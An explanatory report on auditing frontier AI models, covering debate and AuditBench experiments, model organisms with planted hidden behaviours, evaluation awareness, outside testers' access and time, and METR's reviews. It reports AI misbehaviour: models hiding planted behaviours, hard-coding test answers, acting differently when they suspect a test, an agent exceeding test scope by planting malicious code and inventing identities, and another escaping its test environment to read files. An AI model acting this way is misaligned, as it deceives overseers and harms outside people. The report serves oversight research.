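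Even the matches between copies of the same model may have been uneven, in the honest side's favour. Developers train commercial models to be truthful, which may make them poor liars. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to argue a consistent position, so that the one defending the falsehood wouldn't drift towards the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an experiment with human debaters, warns that its judges' high accuracy may be partly due to mistakes by the dishonest side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025), GPT-4o did much worse when it had to argue against its own view. The same experiment matched different models against each other, and OpenAI's o3 came out well ahead, but the questions were subjective, so the results can't show whether a stronger debater beat a weaker one that was defending the truth.

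A few results do bear on particular inequalities between opponents:

- **Words.** The critic in Kenton and colleagues (2026) had a word limit, while the solver's initial solution had none. Training went about equally well with limits of 50 and 150 words, and much better than with no limit. A challenger can apparently manage with far less space than the producer when errors are as easy to point to as they are in mathematics. The researchers worry that short critiques can't explain subtler faults.
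- **The last word.** Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference between debates in which both sides wrote at once and debates in which one side could answer the other's latest argument. Carro and colleagues avoided the second format because their earlier work had found that it could favour whoever spoke second.
- **Practice.** In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues (2026) used critics that did not train alongside the solver. These did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The researchers don't say how capable the critics were, so the cause could be weakness or a failure to adapt to the solver's new tactics.
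- **Ability.** *When Order Matters* (2026) examined discussions that mixed weak and strong models, and found that a strong model's influence grew with its lead in accuracy. A more accurate model ought to have more influence, so this doesn't show that it could also win others over to a wrong answer.

Unequal information has not been tested. It may be the inequality that matters most to an outside auditor, and the proofs about debate give no guarantee when the liar has private knowledge. The hidden-text experiments would be easy to adapt to test this. Researchers could let the dishonest debater read the whole story, give the honest one only half of it or a limited number of searches, and measure how quickly the judge's accuracy falls.

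## Experiments that vary the auditor's access to the model

Auditing experiments come closer than debate experiments to testing the effects of unequal information, because researchers can give the same investigator different kinds of access to the same model. These experiments are also relevant to a dispute over how much access an auditor needs.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has to guess which inputs matter tends to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A system may also pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. White-box attacks find unusual failures more reliably, so they are a harder test to pass. Google, a producer, took a different view in its 2021 comments on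 the EU's draft AI Act, claiming there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit. According to the paper, the same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or procedure can't say much about the final system. Queries reveal little about trade secrets, and they let the auditor try situations that haven't come up yet. The same audit can be used on many systems and still works after a developer changes a model's design. The paper adds that this kind of audit works better on AI than on people. Staff in a hiring audit can pretend to be fairer than they are, while the results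 of querying an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

The two positions are closer than they sound, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that black-box audits can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. The practical question is how much more an auditor finds with greater access, and neither paper measured this.

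### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, two on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and two on 40,000 documents that described it. At first the models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained each one not to, using one of two methods. The milder method trained a model only on answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stricter one also penalised answers that did.

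The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the target, including in long conversations, and write its standing instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. There were 16 runs for each combination of target and configuration, more than 11,000 in total.

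| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling, with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the automatic prompts | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
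| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

*Steering* means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to shift its answers, here towards honesty. The other four white-box tools were a second kind of steering and three ways of translating activations into words or labelled features. All four did worse than the three best black-box tools.

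These averages combine targets with very different results. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stricter training, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than ordinary chat. Text completion with automatic prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, which implies a success rate of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. In the hardest group, models trained on demonstrations and given the stricter training, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

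These results count against the idea that white-box tools are automatically better, but they don't settle the dispute over access. The experiment compared tools one at a time, and an auditor who has a model's weights can also use every black-box tool. The experiment also didn't test gradient-based attacks or fine-tuning by the auditor, which make up much of Casper and colleagues' case. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to detect models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

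A good tool can replace many repeated runs. One target is sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of this target, auditors using ordinary chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, while those using text completion or prefilling with automatic prompts found it in 15. At the lower rate, an auditor would need about 47 runs for a 95% chance of at least one correct guess. Those runs would also produce 470 guesses, most of them wrong, and the auditor would have to check them all.

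### Evidence that the investigator failed to use

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

The investigator often barely used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The automatic versions helped because they generated many varied prompts without needing the investigator to think of them.

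Tools could also distract the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. Half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which was not among the planted behaviours. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

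Even when the evidence was plain, the investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A white-box tool found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

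Better access therefore does little for a challenger who lacks the expertise to interpret what it reveals. Knowing what to look for helps, and the producer often knows more about this than the challenger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty at the three lower levels of auditor information, even when the auditor knew the condition that activated it. A producer's training records might supply the missing information.

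### What counted as black-box

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which software has inserted markers to show who is speaking, and it continues that text. The three best tools in AuditBench all depend on changing it:

- **Text completion** leaves out the markers, so the model continues the text as it would any other document.
- **User-turn sampling** ends the text with a marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's next message.
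- **Prefilling** supplies the first words of the model's own answer.

These methods can get around training that affects only what a model writes in its own turn. When the investigator had the Anthropic-flattering model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

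All three methods count as black-box because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, but they require control over the raw text. The researchers had that control because they ran an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model have only the control its interface allows, and interfaces have become more restrictive.

In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic once promoted prefilling as a "unique ability" of its models. A 2026 release note from the software company Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, states that Claude models from version 4.6 on do not support it. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that trying to prefill an answer returns an error. Fable 5.1 also rejects changes to the settings that control how random its outputs are, according to the documentation for LiteLLM,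 a program that connects to many companies' models. OpenAI labelled its text-completion interface "legacy" in 2023 and said it had no plans to release new public models on it.

Other kinds of access are closing too. OpenAI stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Anthropic returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form. Customers could sometimes get a model to print that reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation, but according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now rejects such edits unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning. This rule applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several slightly older models. On Claude Opus 5.5, requests to reproduce internal reasoning may also be refused,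 according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

Anthropic says it protects the reasoning to prevent *distillation*, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's outputs without permission. This is a real commercial and safety concern, but the same measures hinder auditors. Of AuditBench's 13 configurations, an ordinary customer of Claude Fable 5.1 could probably reproduce only ordinary chat and Petri, which succeeded 35.5% and 30.9% of the time. The customer could not use the three methods that exceeded 50%, even though they are nominally black-box.

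This inequality looks fairly easy to repair. A company could let approved auditors control the raw text without giving them the weights, and it could limit the risk of distillation through contracts and by monitoring how auditors use the model. Companies vary in how much access they give selected evaluators. The problem doesn't arise with open-weight models, since anyone with enough computing power can use all of these methods.

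### What makes a planted bias recoverable

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that how researchers plant a flaw is related to how well auditing tools recover it.

Wang and colleagues re-examined a collection of small models with hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. The original training used one-word answers and had damaged some models so badly that they gave no reasons for a decision when asked. An auditor learns less from questioning such a model than from questioning an undamaged one. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with a method that compares better and worse answers, which restored much of their general ability. One white-box tool tended to recover a model's rule more accurately the more ability the model had regained. But training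 can also make white-box tools look better than they would on a more natural flaw, because narrow fine-tuning sometimes leaves traces in a model's activations that reveal what the training was about.

Wang and colleagues then planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, using medical questions. The biased models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor saw ten answers from cases where the bias was present and had 15 turns to investigate. Each white-box reading used two turns. Across 163 models, the auditor identified the racial bias best and the age bias worst. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering worsened the results for age.

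Black-box auditing worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. The correlation between auditing success and these mentions was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Encrypting a commercial model's reasoning can therefore deprive auditors of useful evidence, because the reasoning may mention a bias that the final answer leaves out. Auditors can still ask for an explanation in the answer, but it may differ from the reasoning.

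Wang and colleagues found that more realistic models were not always harder to audit, so researchers can't assume that results from less realistic models are an upper limit on auditors' success. Models with the gender bias revealed less about it if they had kept more of their ability to chat, while models with the racial bias revealed more if they had kept more of their medical accuracy. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that preserving a model's abilities causes either effect.

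### Models that recognise tests

Querying a system accurately shows how it will behave only if it behaves the same way in an audit as in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that this condition no longer holds because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and adjust its behaviour.

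In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A standard audit that left the reasoning alone could therefore have underestimated the rate of covert actions by nearly half. Ordinary black-box access doesn't let an auditor edit the reasoning, so it doesn't allow this experiment.

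Auditors who can only read a model's reasoning can also miss evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found explicit remarks about being tested in 0.8% of cases, and internal signs of evaluation awareness without any such remark in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

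Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to be able to see the model's raw reasoning and activations, fine-tune the model, and test versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to use steering if the company uses it to make its own tests more realistic. More generally, evaluators should have the same kinds of access as the company's own testers, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well.

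Apollo Research evaluates frontier models for AI companies, so it would benefit from this access itself. It expects signals in a model's activations to be harder to suppress through training than its outputs. AuditBench gives some reason for caution, since its white-box tools did worse than ordinary chat after the stricter training against confession. But an AuditBench investigator had to work out which of many possible behaviours a model was hiding, while a test for evaluation awareness looks for one thing the auditor can specify beforehand. The case for white-box access is probably strongest when the auditor already has a hypothesis.

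Access to a model's internals also addresses a problem that a larger budget can't solve. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running ten times as many recognisable tests only measures its behaviour in tests more precisely. An auditor without this access could make the tests more realistic, but would have trouble knowing whether the model still recognised them.

### From planted behaviours to frontier systems

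When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can count how often an auditor finds it, which they cannot do for the unknown faults of a frontier model. These success rates give a rough idea of how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would find the behaviour 58% of the time, as with AuditBench's best tool, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the auditor would find it only 22% of the time, the average for the hardest group, the chance falls to about 8%.

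AuditBench's investigator knew that a behaviour had been planted and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find, and a challenger who presented a judge with ten accusations, nine of them false, would soon lose credibility. The experiment therefore measures the ability to find a flaw much better than the ability to prove one.

The flaws may also be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, and warn that flaws which emerge more diffusely during training may be harder to find. Their main results come from a single base model, and even on that model the ranking of tools changed with the training method. The experiments can show that an auditing method fails under known conditions, or that an investigator may miss evidence it already has, but they can't establish how often auditors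 would detect flaws in today's most capable models or that black-box tools would beat white-box ones on them.

Auditors also differ in ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that red-team success falls sharply once the tested model is more capable than the tester. In AuditBench and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the investigator was a newer and generally more capable model than its target. An outsider auditing the most capable model on the market has no stronger model to use as an investigator.

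## How much time and access outside evaluators of frontier models receive

Outside evaluators usually examine a frontier model in the last days or weeks before its release, with whatever access the company agrees to give. The clearest public standard for how long they should have is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice.

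### Two scales for comparing evaluations

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to fill this gap. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; the model's written reasoning; versions from different stages of training; a version without refusal training; the option to switch off safety filters | Topics included in and left out of the training data; the model's standing instructions; brief statements about the company's own test results; how the safety filters work and perform | At least 20 business days |
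| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | The model's connections to tools and data; a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fully customised fine-tuning; direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

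AL1 is a form of black-box access, but it gives evaluators much more than customers get, because customers can't turn off the filters. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. In January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so some companies may have given more access than they reported.

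More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, output probabilities let an evaluator make a precise estimate with fewer queries, which helps when time is short. But a large set of internal documents is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels apply to the company as well as the model, because a company may have a well-controlled public product and a riskier internal system that the auditor never sees.

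| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | The model through black-box access, with filters off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
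| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, with white-box access, and any area of concern | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole organisation and its hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice by January 2026. At that level the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, so the audit can catch honest mistakes but offers little protection if the company is dishonest.

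### Documented testing windows

Companies describe some outside tests in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology and biosecurity. The last column converts each period to working days.

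| Model and release date | Evaluator | Disclosed period | Working days (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | 11–15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
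| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

None of these periods reaches 20 business days, so none meets even AL1's time requirement, though the tests of the first three releases predate the Code. The GPT-5 evaluation came closest. METR received a first version on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. But the evaluation took three weeks, and it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the release. OpenAI also required METR to submit its report for approval.

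Some earlier red-teaming lasted longer. Red-teaming of GPT-4o ran for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, but OpenAI didn't disclose how long each tester had access. In other cases, the disclosed period may overstate the time for testing, because an evaluator who receives a model seven days before launch may have to finish well before then. The evaluator may also be testing a different version from the one the public gets.

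The table can include only disclosed tests, and many models had outside evaluations whose length nobody published. Google's only entry is "a number of weeks" of black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, so although Anthropic has the shortest windows in the table, we can't conclude that it gives evaluators less time than Google does. By the unravelling argument from economics, readers have some reason to suspect that undisclosed windows were short, because a company always knows how long it gave an evaluator and publishing the number takes almost no effort. The suspicion is weaker if the contract keeps the terms confidential or the company never thought to include them.

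Extra time and computing power can change the results considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successful runs and found that the model had exploited loopholes in some tasks, the estimate fell to about six hours. In one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, models did up to 59% better when the institute raised the limit on the text they could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and they were still improving at the higher limit.

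Evaluators also need time to check repairs. After six hours of expert red-teaming on GPT-5.5, AISI found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own external red-teaming confirmed that they now blocked all verified serious jailbreaks for hacking. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the flaw was fixed.

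### The missing verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. The system card doesn't state how long Apollo had access. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to develop to take a significant amount of time.

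How should a reader interpret this? Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw. If evaluators run out of time equally often with flawed and sound models, a missing verdict leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%. But suspicious behaviour takes time to investigate. If evaluators fail to reach a verdict on 70% of flawed models and 40% of sound ones, the chance rises to

(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 16%.

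The lack of a verdict from Apollo is at most weak evidence against the model. It is stronger evidence about the testing conditions, and it should make readers more cautious about findings of no problems from other evaluators who had only a few days. It also shows that Anthropic did not make the release conditional on Apollo's assessment.

Apollo's decision was useful to readers because the system card disclosed it. If the card had only listed Apollo among the testers, many people would have assumed that Apollo was satisfied. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and recommends that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors count the refusal against it, which is called an *adverse inference*. Financial auditors already have a similar rule. The paper applies the inference to refusals of access, but asking companies to justify an unusually short testing window would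 be a small step.

### Releases since June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cited thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, AISI and other organisations, none of which found a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz. This total measures effort but doesn't measure how long the testers had. Fifty people working full time can put in 2,000 hours in a week, but they still have only that week to develop their tests.

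In August, AISI reported that some of its tests of Mythos 5's hacking abilities had gone wrong. The tests ran with Anthropic's safeguards off and internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how one AI agent in the same series of tests tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring.

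The next month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Ticong gives no reason for the decision, but notes that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though access to that model was also restricted. In earlier work with Anthropic, government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and security information, and their findings had led the company to change its defences. AISI could still find flaws after a release, but too late to affect it. Mythos 5.1 did have some outside testing, and its system card discloses that a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI.

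On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) explains that the stated purpose was to ensure US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, and American companies could again give AISI early access, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

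A challenger can therefore lose access even when the producer is willing to give it. If these reports are right, AISI, a government institute with long-standing relationships with both companies, had no time with three major models before their release.

### Testers without a contract

Many independent researchers have no agreement with the company and test models as ordinary customers. They risk legal action and the loss of their accounts, partly because a safety test can look just like an attempt at misuse.

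Outside evaluators may also be unable to tell which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because Anthropic's filters refused some of their prompts and sent others to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model was responding. Anthropic also required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, so some evaluators held back their private test questions.

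The best-known remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testers, which researchers proposed in 2024. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It treats a safe harbour as one term that a developer and an evaluator could put in a contract, alongside a duty to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. That would help evaluators who have already negotiated access, but researchers without a contract would still depend on the company's goodwill. A safe harbour also would not give testers an unfiltered model or a way to know which version they had tested.

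Schemes for reporting flaws are also incomplete. Computer security researchers often practise *coordinated disclosure*: they tell the company first and publish once it has had time to fix the problem. Hurel and colleagues recommend the same for jailbreaks, but as of May 2026 they found no comprehensive framework for publicly reporting the misuse or exploitation of AI models, including cases that outside evaluators or academics discover. They also found no international standard for giving third parties access.

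### Why companies limit access

OpenAI's playbook hardly discusses the reasons. It recommends that evaluators publish details of the system they tested, their methods and their budget, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", but doesn't specify those concerns. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to models' reasoning in some tests. This helped when Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition.

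Hurel and colleagues set out the security case in more detail, rating the risks of each type of access. They rate permission to modify a model as the most dangerous overall, because a malicious evaluator, or someone using an evaluator's stolen password, could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. Read access to the weights creates a high risk of theft. Even ordinary queries carry a medium risk, since a rival could train a copy on the answers. Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

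Most of the real-world examples that Hurel and colleagues give don't involve evaluators. The closest is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a file-sharing network. But Meta had given researchers the model itself, which evaluators rarely need if they can run white-box tests through an interface. Hurel and colleagues also suggest giving evaluators accounts that expire automatically and only the access each test requires. Some risk remains, because output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size.

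Security concerns explain limits on deep access much better than they explain short access periods. If AISI can be trusted with a model for three working days, letting it keep the same access for 20 seems unlikely to add much danger, although Hurel and colleagues warn that long-term access lets an attacker gradually extract more information.

Speed and cost are more plausible reasons for the short windows. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release, and that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator tests the wrong version. They suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes spreading the work out. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major changes as they occur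 and monitor the system automatically in between. That would leave less work for the days before a release, though someone would still need to test the final version.

Confidentiality is harder to settle because both sides have something to protect. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies log evaluators' sessions and look for suspicious patterns in their queries. But these logs would also reveal the evaluators' private tests, and a company could then train its model to pass them, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends test environments that the company can't observe. *Secure enclaves*, protected areas of a computer that hide data even from the machine's owner, could in principle keep the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the company. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not used commercially. The technique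 also requires all parties to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues expect it will have to become more efficient before companies can rely on it for large models.

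## METR's reviews of AI companies under different terms

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times since October 2025, under quite different terms. Because METR's aims stayed much the same, the reviews give some idea of what a challenger gains from deeper access and what it loses when the company controls publication. The comparison is rough because the models and questions also changed.

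### Checking the company's own argument

Most of these reviews began with a *risk report*, in which a company sets out how much danger its models pose and why. The earliest was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report.

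METR could therefore see information that the public would not. But its reviewers acknowledged that they had to trust many of Anthropic's statements, and that their methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review. A reviewer who relies on a company's own account can find gaps in its reasoning much more easily than false statements.

In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on similar terms. Anthropic gave METR (2026) a version containing five passages that the public one lacked, along with other non-public material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone could have made that observation, and METR could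 make it only because its review came out five weeks after the release.

Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions. METR published both reviews and recommended the first to readers. Publishing both prevents a problem that can arise when a company fixes its report before publication, which is that criticism of the original can look unfounded or disappear.

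Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly based on a survey about how people used Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key field.

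For that review, METR also used non-public information from an earlier one. An evaluator who returns to the same company knows better each time where to look, which is one of the advantages Galanter attributed to repeat players in court.

### Four companies and a silent exit

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment instead of checking a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast they were improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

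No company could veto that report. METR sent all four a draft for notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to comments. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which METR called a subjective judgment. Some unmentioned redactions removed interesting details that supported the report's main claims.

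Each company could withdraw from METR's pilot without public disclosure until it approved the release of its information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise, and two leave when their private drafts reveal a serious problem. The public report then covers only the four companies with no serious problems, and readers who don't know about the other two will think the industry safer than it is. Nothing suggests that any company left the pilot, but the terms would have kept a departure secret.

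A company's right to leave can affect an evaluator even if no company uses it, because an evaluator who argues too hard over one redaction may lose everything else the company has supplied. METR was unusually open about this pressure. It wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this had affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. For example, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

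METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. It says the unflattering claims it left out were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. No redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also had more direct access and more editorial independence than in previous outside evaluations, some of which needed a company's approval before publication. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

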